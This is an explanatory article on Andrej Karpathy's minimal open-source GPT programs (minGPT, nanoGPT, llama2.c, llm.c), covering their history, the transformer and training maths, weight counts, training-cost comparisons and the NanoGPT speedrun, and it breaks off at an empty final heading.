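# Andrej Karpathy's minimal open-source LLM code: minGPT, nanoGPT, llama2.c and llm.c

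## The four programs and the ideas needed to read them

minGPT, nanoGPT, llama2.c and llm.c are four small open-source programs that Andrej Karpathy published between August 2020 and April 2024. Each of them trains or runs a language model of the GPT kind, the kind behind ChatGPT, and Karpathy kept the core of each short enough to read from top to bottom. Karpathy is an AI researcher who took his doctorate at Stanford, was a founding member of OpenAI and later directed AI at Tesla. He is also a teacher, who designed Stanford's first deep learning course and has since lectured on YouTube about how to build language models.

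### What a GPT does

A GPT (generative pretrained transformer) continues text. It works on tokens, which are pieces of text, each represented by an integer. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. In Karpathy's *microgpt*, a 2026 guide to a 200-line Python program that trains a GPT on about 32,000 names, each of the 26 letters is a token and one extra token marks where a name begins and ends, so the vocabulary has 27 tokens. The name "emma" becomes six tokens, with the marker before and after its four letters. GPT-2, the model family that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

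The integers go into a transformer, the neural network design behind all GPT models. It is a stack of blocks, each containing attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. The network outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. In his first README for *minGPT* (the page that introduces the project's code), Karpathy called GPT "not a complicated model". He wrote that most of the remaining difficulty lies in processing many stretches of text at once so that training is efficient.

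Whether the probabilities are any good depends on the weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers inside the network. They start out random. Training adjusts them by running the model over text whose next token is already known and measuring the loss, the average negative log probability that the model gave to the correct token:

L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability given to the i-th correct token and n is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. With 27 tokens and random weights, each token gets a probability of about 1/27, so the loss starts near ln 27, or 3.3. After 1,000 training steps, Karpathy's tiny model reaches about 2.37, equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about 1 in 11. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the loss starts near ln 50,257, or 10.8. Losses are therefore comparable only between models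 that use the same tokens and are measured on the same text.

The program uses gradients to determine which way to move each weight. A weight's gradient measures how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The backward pass computes these gradients. Most researchers never write a backward pass themselves; they use PyTorch, a Python library that computes gradients automatically from the model's code. Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from already trained weights, usually with smaller adjustments and new text.

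Inference means running a trained model to produce text, with its weights fixed. It needs no loss and no backward pass, so a program that only does inference can be much simpler than one that trains.

### Code, weights and data

In *Intro to Large Language Models*, a talk for a general audience, Karpathy (2023) described a language model as two files. In his example, the 70-billion-weight model from Meta's Llama 2 family, one file holds 140 gigabytes of weights and the other holds about 500 lines of C code to run them. Willison (2023) pointed out that 140 gigabytes is two bytes for each of the 70 billion weights. Karpathy said the hard part is obtaining the weights, and the code is nearly trivial by comparison.

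A company can publish a model's code, weights or training data while keeping the others private. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 and the code that defines the model but, as Karpathy complained in the *minGPT* README, no code for training it. It also never released WebText, the collection of web pages on which it trained GPT-2. Anyone who wants to repeat the training has to use OpenWebText, which Karpathy describes in the *nanoGPT* README as a best-effort open reproduction. "Open weights" is the usual term for weights that anyone can download, whether or not the training code or the data are public too.

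Karpathy's four programs contain only code and mostly use weights and data released by other people, although he also trained some very small models and put them online. He trained one of these, with 15 million weights, on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. At four bytes per weight, the download is about 60 megabytes.

### Dates, sizes and licence

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the date Karpathy created the repository (the online folder that holds a project's files) for each of minGPT, nanoGPT and llama2.c. For llm.c, the best indication of the date is a blog note that Willison (2024) posted on 9 April 2024.

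| Program | Date | Language | Approximate length | Purpose | Karpathy's job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minGPT | 17 August 2020 | Python, with PyTorch | 300 lines for the model | Teach how a GPT works | Tesla |
| nanoGPT | 28 December 2022 | Python, with PyTorch | Two files of 300 lines each | Train and fine-tune medium-sized GPTs | Between jobs |
| llama2.c | 23 July 2023 | C for inference, PyTorch for training | One C file, later about 700 lines | Run small Llama 2 models | OpenAI |
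| llm.c | April 2024 | C, then also CUDA | 1,000 lines for the first version | Train GPT-2 without PyTorch | Had left OpenAI |

The line counts measure different things. minGPT and nanoGPT are short partly because they rely heavily on PyTorch, a very large library. The C file in llama2.c depends on no such library, but it only does inference. The thousand lines of llm.c include a handwritten backward pass. Of the four programs, llm.c shows the reader the most of the whole computation in its own code, although its first version is more than three times as long as minGPT's model file.

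All four programs carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the code as long as copies keep the copyright and licence notice. The licence also disclaims any warranty. A company may build the code into a closed product without publishing its changes, according to SourcePulse's catalogue entry *minGPT by karpathy*. The licence covers only Karpathy's code, so anyone who loads Meta's weights into llama2.c must still follow Meta's terms for those weights.

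### How each program led to the next

Karpathy wrote minGPT because he found the existing code hard to follow. OpenAI's code did not include training. The library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes AI models, was complete, but he estimated that simple language modelling left as much as 90% of some of its large functions unused. minGPT put the model in one file and a general training loop in another, with notebooks that trained small models to add numbers or to imitate text letter by letter. Karpathy wrote that the code might be able to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-2 with some additions, but that he had not tried because of the cost.

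A later *minGPT* README lists a third file, which converts text to tokens exactly as OpenAI's code does, along with a folder of projects, instructions for installing *minGPT* as a library, some unit tests and a to-do list ranging from distributed training to a dialogue agent. By the end of 2022 Karpathy thought the program had become too complicated, but he was reluctant to make large changes because the notebooks, blogs, courses and books that referred to it would no longer match the code.

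So he started again with *nanoGPT*, which he described in its README as a rewrite that puts "teeth over education". By "teeth" he meant that the code should reproduce medium-sized published models, even if speeding it up made some of it less transparent. Reproducing a model here means training a new one from scratch until it matches the published model's measured performance. His target was GPT-2 (124M), the smallest of the four GPT-2 sizes, with about 124 million weights. One of nanoGPT's two main files defines the model and can load OpenAI's weights into it, and the other contains the training loop. He intended people to edit these files directly, whereas minGPT had become a library to import.

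The slogan exaggerates the break. The first exercise in nanoGPT's README, a three-minute training run on the works of Shakespeare, is for non-professionals, and Karpathy still advertised the code as plain and readable. He also kept the program small. Willison put it at about 600 lines of Python five days after Karpathy opened the repository. A much later set of study notes on *nanoGPT* lists about 330 lines in the model file and 336 in the training file, so the program grew very little even though many people wanted to extend it.

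llama2.c began as a weekend project. Karpathy's account of it survives in *A Go port of llama2.c*, a translation of the program into another programming language. He took nanoGPT, altered it to follow Meta's Llama 2 design in place of GPT-2, and spent most of the effort on a new inference program in C, a language with far less machinery between the programmer and the computer than Python has. He credited llama.cpp, an existing C and C++ program for running Llama models, as the inspiration. Because he wanted something "super minimal", he wrote in a single model design and a single number format and allowed no dependencies.

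Those choices limit the size of the models the program can run. The number format takes four bytes per weight, and SourceForge's *llama2 c.mirror* puts the practical limit at around 7 billion weights. The 70-billion-weight model in Karpathy's talk, which he gave four months after starting llama2.c, illustrated the two-file idea but was well beyond what his own program could comfortably run. Other people also contributed to llama2.c. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* records 352 changes in the repository, of which Karpathy made 158 and 94 other people made the rest.

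With llm.c, Karpathy removed PyTorch from training as well. He opens an early README for *llm.c* by pointing out that users no longer need to install 245 megabytes of PyTorch and 107 megabytes of cPython, the standard Python interpreter. He chose GPT-2 as the first model because he regarded it as the "grand-daddy of LLMs", the first to combine the parts that modern LLMs use. The first thousand lines ran on an ordinary processor, and Karpathy still listed the CUDA version as current work when Willison described the program as C on top of CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors (GPUs). The CUDA version soon followed, at about 3,000 lines. Summify's *llm.c's Origin and the Future of LLM Compilers*, a machine-made summary of a talk Karpathy gave to GPU programmers, attributes the project to his frustration with PyTorch's complexity and with its errors when compiling code.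 That fits the README, though a machine-made summary is weak evidence of his motives.

llama2.c and llm.c both derive from nanoGPT, and neither replaced the other. Karpathy made llama2.c by changing nanoGPT's model design. llm.c is connected to nanoGPT through the PyTorch program he checks its C code against, which is nanoGPT with small changes.

### The jobs alongside

Karpathy's website lists his jobs by year as OpenAI from 2015 to 2017, Tesla from 2017 to 2022, OpenAI again from 2023 to 2024, and educational videos from 2024. At Tesla he ran the computer vision team for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, so minGPT, a language model program, was outside his main work. He announced his departure from Tesla in July 2022, opened the nanoGPT repository in December, and announced his return to OpenAI six weeks later, on 9 February 2023. He published llama2.c while working at OpenAI and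 built it around a competitor's model. OpenAI confirmed in February 2024 that he had left, and llm.c appeared about eight weeks later. He founded an education company, Eureka Labs, in July 2024 and joined Anthropic in May 2026.

Karpathy released code even when he had an employer to consider. Two of the four programs date from periods when he worked full-time at companies that kept most of their own code private. The dates don't show what those employers allowed, or what he knew but left out.

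### Where the programs stand now

Karpathy has treated minGPT as semi-archived since January 2023 and sends readers to nanoGPT for newer work. In November 2025 he added a notice to nanoGPT's README that it too is "now very old and deprecated", that visitors probably want its successor nanochat, and that he is leaving the old code up "for posterity". The study notes on *nanoGPT* reproduce this notice. RepoPilot, a service that assesses code repositories, also reports it and expects no further maintenance. "Deprecated" means that the author advises against starting anything new with the code, though it still works and anyone may still copy it.

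nanochat, which Willison (2025) described when it came out that October, covers the whole path from raw text to a chatbot with a web page to talk to it, in around 8,000 lines. That is more than ten times the length of nanoGPT, and Karpathy brought PyTorch back to do it. Four months later he went to the other extreme with microgpt and its 200 lines, and named nanoGPT as one of the projects that had led there. llama2.c has been quiet for longer: Ecosyste.ms found in late October 2026 that the last change dated from August 2024.

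Almost everything a model learns from its training text is stored in its weights, and these files contain no weights. How much can a reader learn about language models from them? Does Karpathy's habit of publishing them show a commitment to openness and to understanding things from the ground up, or only that he enjoys writing small programs and giving them away?

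## What the source code makes visible

Karpathy (2022) defines nanoGPT's model in `model.py`, where a reader can follow exactly what a GPT does with a piece of text. With the settings for GPT-2 (124M), the model has 12 blocks, represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, and processes at most 1,024 tokens at a time. A separate library, published by OpenAI, converts the text to tokens.

### From tokens to probabilities

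The model has a table with a row of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary and a second table with a row for each position. Researchers call these rows embeddings. For each token in the text, the program looks up the rows for the token and its position and adds them. Without the position row, a token would enter the network as the same numbers wherever it appeared.

The vectors then go through the blocks. Each block makes two additions:

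x ← x + attention(norm₁(x))

x ← x + feedforward(norm₂(x))

These are residual additions. The block adds to x and never replaces it, so a direct path runs from the embeddings to the output. The normalisation rescales each vector to mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. Jay's *Layernorm* reposts a tutorial in which Karpathy explains that GPT-2 moved this step to the start of each branch, which keeps the direct path clean and helps training.

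For attention, the program multiplies each normalised vector by a learned matrix to get three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. It cuts each of these into 12 heads of 64 numbers, and every head does the same calculation with its own share:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and d, the size of the head, is 64. QKᵀ scores every pair of positions by taking the dot product of one position's query with the other's key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the size of the head. The mask M adds 0 to the score of a current or earlier token and minus infinity to the score of a later one. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, which gives fractions that add up to 1, with 0 for every later token. If the third token in a text scores 2, 1 and 0 against the first, the second and itself,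 the fractions are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the head's output is the sum of the three value vectors weighted by those fractions. In *train_gpt2.c*, llm.c's C version of the same model, a loop that stops at the current token serves as the mask.

Another matrix combines the 12 heads' results into 768 numbers. The feed-forward layer then uses one matrix to expand each vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a function called GELU to each number, and uses a second matrix to shrink the result back to 768. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. Without it, the two matrix multiplications would be equivalent to a single one.

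After the last block and a final normalisation, the program takes the dot product of the vector with every row of the token table, which gives one score per token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. nanoGPT uses the same table to turn input tokens into vectors and to score the possible output tokens.

minGPT's model file does nearly the same computation. The most visible difference is in attention, which minGPT always writes out step by step. nanoGPT calls a single fused PyTorch operator where one is available and keeps five written-out lines as a fallback. The library's developers used nanoGPT as their example of the operator in PyTorch's *Accelerating Large Language Models with Accelerated Transformers*. It is a fair illustration of "teeth over education": the formula is still in the file, but the code that normally runs is out of sight.

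minGPT gives the output layer its own table, so a model of GPT-2's size trained from scratch has about 38.6 million extra weights, which minGPT's printed count leaves out. nanoGPT makes the bias terms (the learned numbers that a layer adds after multiplying) optional and turns them off by default in training, with a comment that this is slightly better and faster.

### One training step

nanoGPT's `train.py` repeats a short cycle. It picks 12 random places in the training file and reads 1,024 tokens from each. The targets are the same stretches moved along by one token. Because of the mask, no position can use the token it has to predict, and one pass through the network makes 12,288 predictions.

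The program computes the loss from these predictions, then runs the backward pass with one line of Python. It does this 40 times with different text, adding up the gradients, before it changes any weight. Each update uses 491,520 tokens. On a machine with eight GPUs, each GPU does five of the 40 repetitions.

Next comes clipping. The program treats all the gradients as one long vector and, if its length exceeds 1.0, scales it down to 1.0, so that one strange batch can't throw the weights far off. Then an optimiser called AdamW changes each weight w, using its gradient g:

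m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η(m̂/(√v̂ + ε) + λw)

Here m is a running average of the gradient and v a running average of its square, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v̂ makes step sizes similar for weights with large and small gradients. The term λw pulls weights toward zero. Karpathy sets λ to 0.1 for matrices and embeddings and to 0 for biases and normalisation weights, whereas in minGPT λ is also 0 for embeddings. The learning rate η rises to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 updates, then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of that by update 600,000.

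With these settings, the planned run would process about 295 billion tokens (600,000 updates of 491,520 tokens each). The training file holds 9.04 billion tokens, so the run would use each part of it about 33 times on average.

### Counting the weights

The code specifies the size of every array, so a reader can work out the number of weights in GPT-2 (124M) by hand. Each block has 7,087,872 weights: 2,362,368 in attention, 4,722,432 in the feed-forward layer and 3,072 in its two normalisations.

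| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position embeddings | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Blocks | 12 × 7,087,872 | 85,054,464 |
| Final normalisation | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
| Total | | 124,439,808 |

The sample run in the llm.c README prints this total. nanoGPT's sizing notebook leaves out the biases and gets 124,337,664 instead. Later versions of llm.c round the vocabulary up to 50,304 rows because GPUs handle that size faster, which brings the total to 124,475,904.

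Attention, the best-known part of a transformer, holds only 23% of this model's weights. The feed-forward layers hold 46%, and the token table holds 31%.

### How llama2.c produces text

llama2.c applies the same ideas to Meta's Llama 2 design, which changes three parts of the block. masuidrive (2023) posted an early copy of its C file, `run.c`, with Japanese comments by GPT-4, and all three changes are visible there.

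Llama 2 replaces layer normalisation with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the square root of its mean square and multiplies the result by learned weights. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean or add a bias.

It also has no table of positions. The program instead takes the numbers in each query and key two at a time and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position p:

(a, b) → (a cos pθ − b sin pθ, a sin pθ + b cos pθ)

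The rotation speed θ is 1 radian per position for the first pair in a head and falls toward 1/10,000 for the last. Rotating two vectors by the same angle doesn't change their dot product, so the rotations' effect on an attention score depends only on how far apart the two tokens are. The code does not rotate the value vectors.

The third change, SwiGLU, adds a matrix to the feed-forward layer:

feedforward(x) = W₂(silu(W₁x) ⊙ W₃x), where silu(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

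The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number, so each number in one branch scales the matching number in the other up or down.

The weights file begins with seven integers that give the model's dimensions, followed by the weights in a fixed order. `run.c` maps this file into memory and starts with the token that marks the beginning of a text. Its main loop computes a score for every possible next token, divides the scores by a temperature, applies softmax, draws a token, prints it and feeds it back in. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens more strongly. At temperature 0 the program always picks the token with the highest score, so the same weights always produce the same text. In this early version the loop runs for a set number of steps and accepts no prompt.

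Each turn of the loop processes one token, but attention also needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so `run.c` stores them in a key-value cache. It can reuse them because the mask prevents later tokens from affecting them. The program discards old queries because later tokens don't need them.

nanoGPT has no such cache. Its `generate` function runs the entire text through the network again for every new token. To produce 256 tokens from a single starting token, nanoGPT processes 1 + 2 + … + 256 = 32,896 positions, and `run.c` processes 256. The price is memory. With the dimensions of GPT-2 (124M) and a full 1,024 tokens, a cache would need about 75 megabytes. The Llama 2 design allows several query heads to share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the cache. The early `run.c` reads the setting for this from the file but doesn't act on it; later code does.

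That later code includes *runq.c*, which stores most weights as 8-bit integers (int8) and needs little more than a quarter of the space. Llama 2 Everywhere, another developer's fork of llama2.c, has a copy in which the additions are labelled, so the original method is easy to pick out. The program splits the weights into groups, finds the largest absolute value in each and divides it by 127 to get the group's scale. It then divides each weight by its group's scale and rounds to a whole number. A group containing 1.27, −0.50 and 0.013 has a scale of 0.01 and becomes 127, −50 and 1. Multiplying back gives 1.27, −0.50 and 0.01, so the smallest weight has lost almost a quarter of its value.

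Before each matrix multiplication, the program rounds the incoming vector in the same way. It multiplies and adds the integers within a group, then applies the two scales. Normalisation, rotation, softmax and the cache stay in 32-bit floating-point numbers. The source shows exactly where precision is lost, but how much the rounding harms the generated text has to be measured.

### What PyTorch does out of sight

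nanoGPT runs the backward pass by calling PyTorch's `backward()`. *train_gpt2.c* doesn't use PyTorch, so it contains seven hand-written backward functions, which it calls in the reverse order of the layers.

The gradient for each token's score is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token was correct, all divided by the number of predictions in the batch. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.2, the gradient for that token's score is proportional to −0.8, and the update raises the score. The other tokens have positive gradients, so the update lowers their scores.

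Layer normalisation takes more work. In the forward direction, for a vector x of C numbers, the function computes:

μ = (1/C) Σ xᵢ

s = 1/√((1/C) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² + ε)

x̂ᵢ = s(xᵢ − μ)

yᵢ = γᵢx̂ᵢ + βᵢ

Here γ and β are learned, and ε is 0.00001. The function saves μ and s because the backward pass will need them. On the way back it receives ∂L/∂yᵢ, the gradient of the loss for each output, and has to find three more:

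∂L/∂βᵢ = ∂L/∂yᵢ

∂L/∂γᵢ = x̂ᵢ ∂L/∂yᵢ

∂L/∂xᵢ = s(gᵢ − mean(g) − x̂ᵢ mean(g x̂)), where gᵢ = γᵢ ∂L/∂yᵢ

The last line has three terms because xᵢ affects the loss through its own output, through the mean that the function subtracts from every number, and through the spread by which the function divides them. The C code labels the terms 1, 2 and 3. Modular's *Autograd Integration & Backward Pass*, a programming exercise on the same layer, gives the same formula. A reader can also check the formula without calculus. Adding the same constant to every xᵢ leaves the output unchanged, so the gradients for x must add up to zero, as they do in this formula.

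The C functions add each gradient to the value already in the array, because one number can affect the loss in several places. The token table, for example, receives one contribution from the output layer at the start of the backward pass and another from the embedding step at the end.

PyTorch also normally manages memory. The C program sets aside 16 arrays for weights and 23 for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass will use. The README's example processes four sequences of 64 tokens and produces 73,323,776 activation values, 35% of which are scores and probabilities over the vocabulary. The attention tables grow with the square of the sequence length, so going from 64 tokens to 1,024 makes them 256 times larger. Fused attention avoids storing these tables in full.

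Training also needs a gradient and AdamW's two running averages for every weight. Counting the weight itself, that makes four numbers, compared with one for inference. For GPT-2 (124M), training therefore needs about 2 gigabytes, not counting activations.

A mistake in a hand-written gradient rarely crashes the program. It usually just makes training go worse, with no obvious cause, so Karpathy checks the C code against PyTorch. His PyTorch program runs a batch and saves the results to a file. The C test loads that file, runs the same batch, and compares the scores and the loss. It then takes ten training steps and checks that the loss matches PyTorch's at each one. If the gradients were wrong, the weights would drift away from PyTorch's, and the losses would normally differ too. The test can't catch a mistake that both programs share, but that risk is modest because the PyTorch program is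 based on nanoGPT, which runs OpenAI's own GPT-2 weights.

llm.c has hidden parts of its own. The readable C file starts from GPT-2 weights that a Python script downloads and converts, so its standard example is fine-tuning on Shakespeare rather than training from nothing. The fast GPU version hands its matrix multiplications to cuBLAS, an Nvidia library whose source is closed.

### What the files leave out

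Anyone can read the code to see how a GPT produces text. These programs compute every output with the arithmetic described above. They don't consult a database of facts, plan sentences in a separate module or change their weights while generating text.

The code doesn't show what the computation accomplishes. nanoGPT uses the same `model.py` for a toy model that imitates Shakespeare one character at a time and for all four sizes of GPT-2. The GPT-2 sizes differ in the number of blocks, the number of heads and the length of the vectors, and nothing in the file is about grammar, geography or arithmetic. Reading the code won't show which weights store what a trained model has learned about these subjects, or how those weights work together.

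The code documents GPT-2, from 2019, and Llama 2, from 2023, so it also cannot show how companies build their most capable models now. Later systems may share much of this design, but confirming that would require other evidence.

The code also omits much of the work of making a modern chatbot, starting with data collection. nanoGPT's preparation script downloads the ready-made OpenWebText dataset of 8,013,769 documents, sets aside 4,007 of them for validation and converts the text to tokens. Other people had already chosen the web pages and extracted and filtered the text.

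The programs also contain no code for training a model to hold a conversation. A company usually turns a text predictor into an assistant by training it on example dialogues and then on judgments of which answers are better. nanoGPT's fine-tuning only continues next-token training on new text. Users can converse with Meta's chat models through llama2.c, but Meta had already trained those models for conversation.

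The code shows only part of the engineering that large clusters require. nanoGPT can train on several machines, and llm.c gained support for multiple GPUs within weeks. But nanoGPT gives every GPU a complete copy of the model and averages the gradients. Splitting one model across GPUs is still on the to-do list in the *nanoGPT* README. Training stores four numbers per weight, at four bytes each, so a model with more than 2.5 billion weights would fill the 40-gigabyte GPUs that Karpathy recommends before storing any activations. nanoGPT saves its progress every 2,000 updates and can resume from there, but someone has to notice that a machine has failed and restart the run.

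## What the training runs and later use show

A full nanoGPT training run takes about four days on a machine with eight A100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre GPU. Karpathy reports in the *nanoGPT* README that the resulting 124-million-weight model has a loss of about 2.85 on OpenWebText. OpenAI's GPT-2 (124M) weights have a loss of 3.12 on the same validation text. These losses correspond to a geometric average probability for the correct token of about 1 in 17 for the new model and 1 in 23 for OpenAI's.

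The lower loss doesn't mean Karpathy's model is better, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, which differs slightly from OpenWebText. When Karpathy fine-tuned OpenAI's weights on OpenWebText for a while, their loss also fell to about 2.85, and he treats that as the fair comparison. OpenAI's next larger model, with 350 million weights, has a loss of 2.84 without fine-tuning, so a reader who missed this correction could conclude that nanoGPT had matched a model almost three times its size.

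With the correction, nanoGPT's model and OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 have roughly the same loss. nanoGPT's short code is therefore enough to match that model on this one measure, without any unpublished tricks OpenAI may have used in training.

The Shakespeare exercise takes far less computation. A model with six blocks trains in three minutes on one A100 and reaches a validation loss of 1.47. A smaller model with four blocks takes about as long on a laptop's processor and reaches 1.88. Both models use single characters as tokens, so neither loss is comparable with 2.85.

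### llm.c's two reproductions

In May 2024 Karpathy trained GPT-2 (124M) again, this time with llm.c. According to *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024), the run used eight A100s and 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text.

llm.c's 90-minute run took one sixty-fourth of nanoGPT's four days, mostly because it processed fewer tokens, not because it was written in C. nanoGPT's planned run covers about 295 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as llm.c's. If the four days are for that whole run, llm.c processed tokens only about twice as fast, on A100s with twice the memory. The final losses don't show which model is better either, because Karpathy measured nanoGPT's on OpenWebText and llm.c's on FineWeb.

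Karpathy also estimated that training a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights would cost about $2,000. A rough calculation supports this. Training cost grows with the number of weights times the number of tokens, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens. The job would therefore be about 85 times as large as the $20 run and cost about $1,700.

Two months later he used llm.c to reproduce the largest GPT-2, which has 1,558 million weights (rounded to either 1.5 or 1.6 billion). The run took 24 hours on eight H100s, the generation after the A100, and cost $672. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), a summary of Karpathy's post, adds that llm.c used less memory and ran faster than a similar PyTorch run. Karpathy warned that he had not fully tuned or stabilised the program and that his evaluations were not comprehensive. People usually judge this run by HellaSwag,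 a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage, but a model can match GPT-2 on that test and still differ from it elsewhere.

### From $43,000 to $73

nanochat brought the cost down again. In Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), the target is CORE, a score that combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The largest GPT-2 scores 0.2565. On 29 January 2026 a nanochat model scored 0.2585 after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s, at a cost of about $73.

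| Run | Date | Chips | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 (1.6B) | 2019 | 32 TPU v3 | 168 hours | about $43,000 | CORE 0.2565 |
| nanoGPT, 124M | 2022–23 | 8 A100 | about 4 days | about $1,300 at the next run's hourly price | loss 2.85 on OpenWebText |
| llm.c, 124M | May 2024 | 8 A100 | 90 minutes | $20 | loss about 3.28 on FineWeb |
| llm.c, 1.6B | July 2024 | 8 H100 | 24 hours | $672 | GPT-2 level on HellaSwag |
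| nanochat | January 2026 | 8 H100 | 3.04 hours | $73 | CORE 0.2585 |

The 2019 cost of about $43,000 is Karpathy's estimate. He multiplied 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips by 168 hours and by $8 per chip-hour, relying on a 2019 Reddit thread and a Hugging Face model card. The drop to $73 is a factor of about 590, which Karpathy rounded to 600 in the summary that Willison (2026) quotes. Over seven years, the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

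Most of the drop in training cost comes from using 24 chip-hours instead of 5,376, a factor of about 220. The price per chip-hour also fell, from $8 to about $3, a factor of 2.7. Karpathy credits the gains to faster chips and better software, algorithms and data, but doesn't work out how much each contributed.

The two runs differ in more than price. Karpathy couldn't train on the unreleased WebText, so he used FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, which may help on the exam-style questions in CORE. nanochat's model also has a different design from GPT-2's. One change, extra embeddings that feed into the attention values, adds about 150 million weights but almost no computation. CORE didn't exist in 2019, so OpenAI couldn't have tuned GPT-2 for it, whereas Karpathy tuned his recipe until it passed GPT-2's score. The $73 is the cost of the final run and excludes the experiments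 that led to it.

His margin over GPT-2 was also small, at 0.002. In early February he cut the time to 2.91 hours and then to 2.76, mainly with 8-bit arithmetic and larger batches. Over these three runs CORE went from 0.2585 to 0.2578 and then 0.2602. The model's loss on validation text improved when CORE fell and worsened when CORE rose. Differences this small are probably mostly noise.

Using the same program doesn't guarantee the same result. *nanochat d24 base champion*, a model card that another user posted on Hugging Face, describes a nanochat model as deep as Karpathy's January model. The user's model reached only about 59% of GPT-2's CORE score.

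The cost of reaching GPT-2's level of performance has fallen sharply, and other people can check this by running the code. The 590-fold drop reflects everything that changed between 2019 and 2026, including the choice of test used to measure performance.

### The speedrun

A public contest offers a cleaner comparison because it keeps the data, the test and the type of machine fixed. The goal of *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024) is to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb's validation text as fast as possible with eight H100s. The target comes from llm.c's 124M run, which takes 45 minutes on that machine. The contest is called the "NanoGPT speedrun" because its starting code, llm.c's PyTorch program, is descended from nanoGPT.

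Contestants may change the model, the optimiser and the batch size, but not the stream of training or validation tokens. Because results vary randomly between runs, contestants must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss meets the target.

By early 2025 the record was three minutes, 15 times faster than the llm.c run. The winning program used 0.73 billion tokens, about 14 times fewer than the 10 billion llm.c had needed. Nearly all of the speedup therefore came from learning more per token, while tokens processed per second rose by only about a tenth.

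One reason was a new optimiser, Muon, which Jordan and Bernstein introduced in the third record. AdamW adjusts the step for each weight separately, whereas Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole. It takes the running average of the gradient, a matrix G, which has a singular value decomposition:

G = USVᵀ

U and V contain directions, and the diagonal matrix S says how strong the update is along each of them. Usually a few directions dominate. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, so that all directions get about the same strength. Computing the decomposition exactly would be too slow, so Muon scales G down to get a starting matrix X and repeats this step five times:

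X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

The step keeps the directions the same and changes each strength s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five rounds, strengths of 0.1 and 0.01 become 0.71 and 0.70. The method doesn't bring every strength to exactly 1, but Jordan and colleagues found that this hardly matters. They estimate that a model learns about 1.5 times as much per token with Muon as with Adam, for less than 2% extra time.

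Muon is the best evidence that work on this small code can matter elsewhere. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted it, and Karpathy uses it in nanochat. Speedrun participants have also used ideas from published research. The Chinese news site TMTPost reported in *彩云科技* (September 2026) that the company Caiyun had set two records with changes to attention and to the connections between blocks. Its researchers had already presented both methods at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

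Later gains were usually small and came from many different changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 changes made in 2025, when the record fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Changes to the model or its training saved about 19 seconds, and engineering work such as faster GPU routines saved about 9.

Such tricks don't always carry over to larger models. Jordan and colleagues scaled up an October 2024 version of their program to 1.5 billion weights and matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233. They put Karpathy's llm.c run at $576, which is the same 24 hours priced at $3 per GPU-hour instead of $3.50. They still doubted that every trick would scale, especially one that limits how large the output scores can get. Karpathy later used that method in nanochat, but found that some of the speedrun's other ideas didn't help there. One setting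 that he had tuned on small models was wrong for a larger one.

By late October 2026 the record was 39.9 seconds, nearly 68 times faster than the llm.c run. Brunborg (2026) then presented a 6.7-second run in *N-gram hinted language modeling*. He used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages that occur only a few times in those 37 billion tokens, including lines from *Moby-Dick*, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while one with hints has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the total gain comes from more ordinary phrases.

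This is a clever use of the hardware, but it changes what the race measures. Brunborg's model, unlike nanoGPT's, can use a large table as well as its weights. The early rules allowed any valid probability model of language and forbade changes to the data pipeline, and a separate 37-billion-token table doesn't fit clearly under either rule. The 39.9-second record had already taken a partly similar approach, with a table of 84.6 million rows for short token sequences.

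### What small code makes possible

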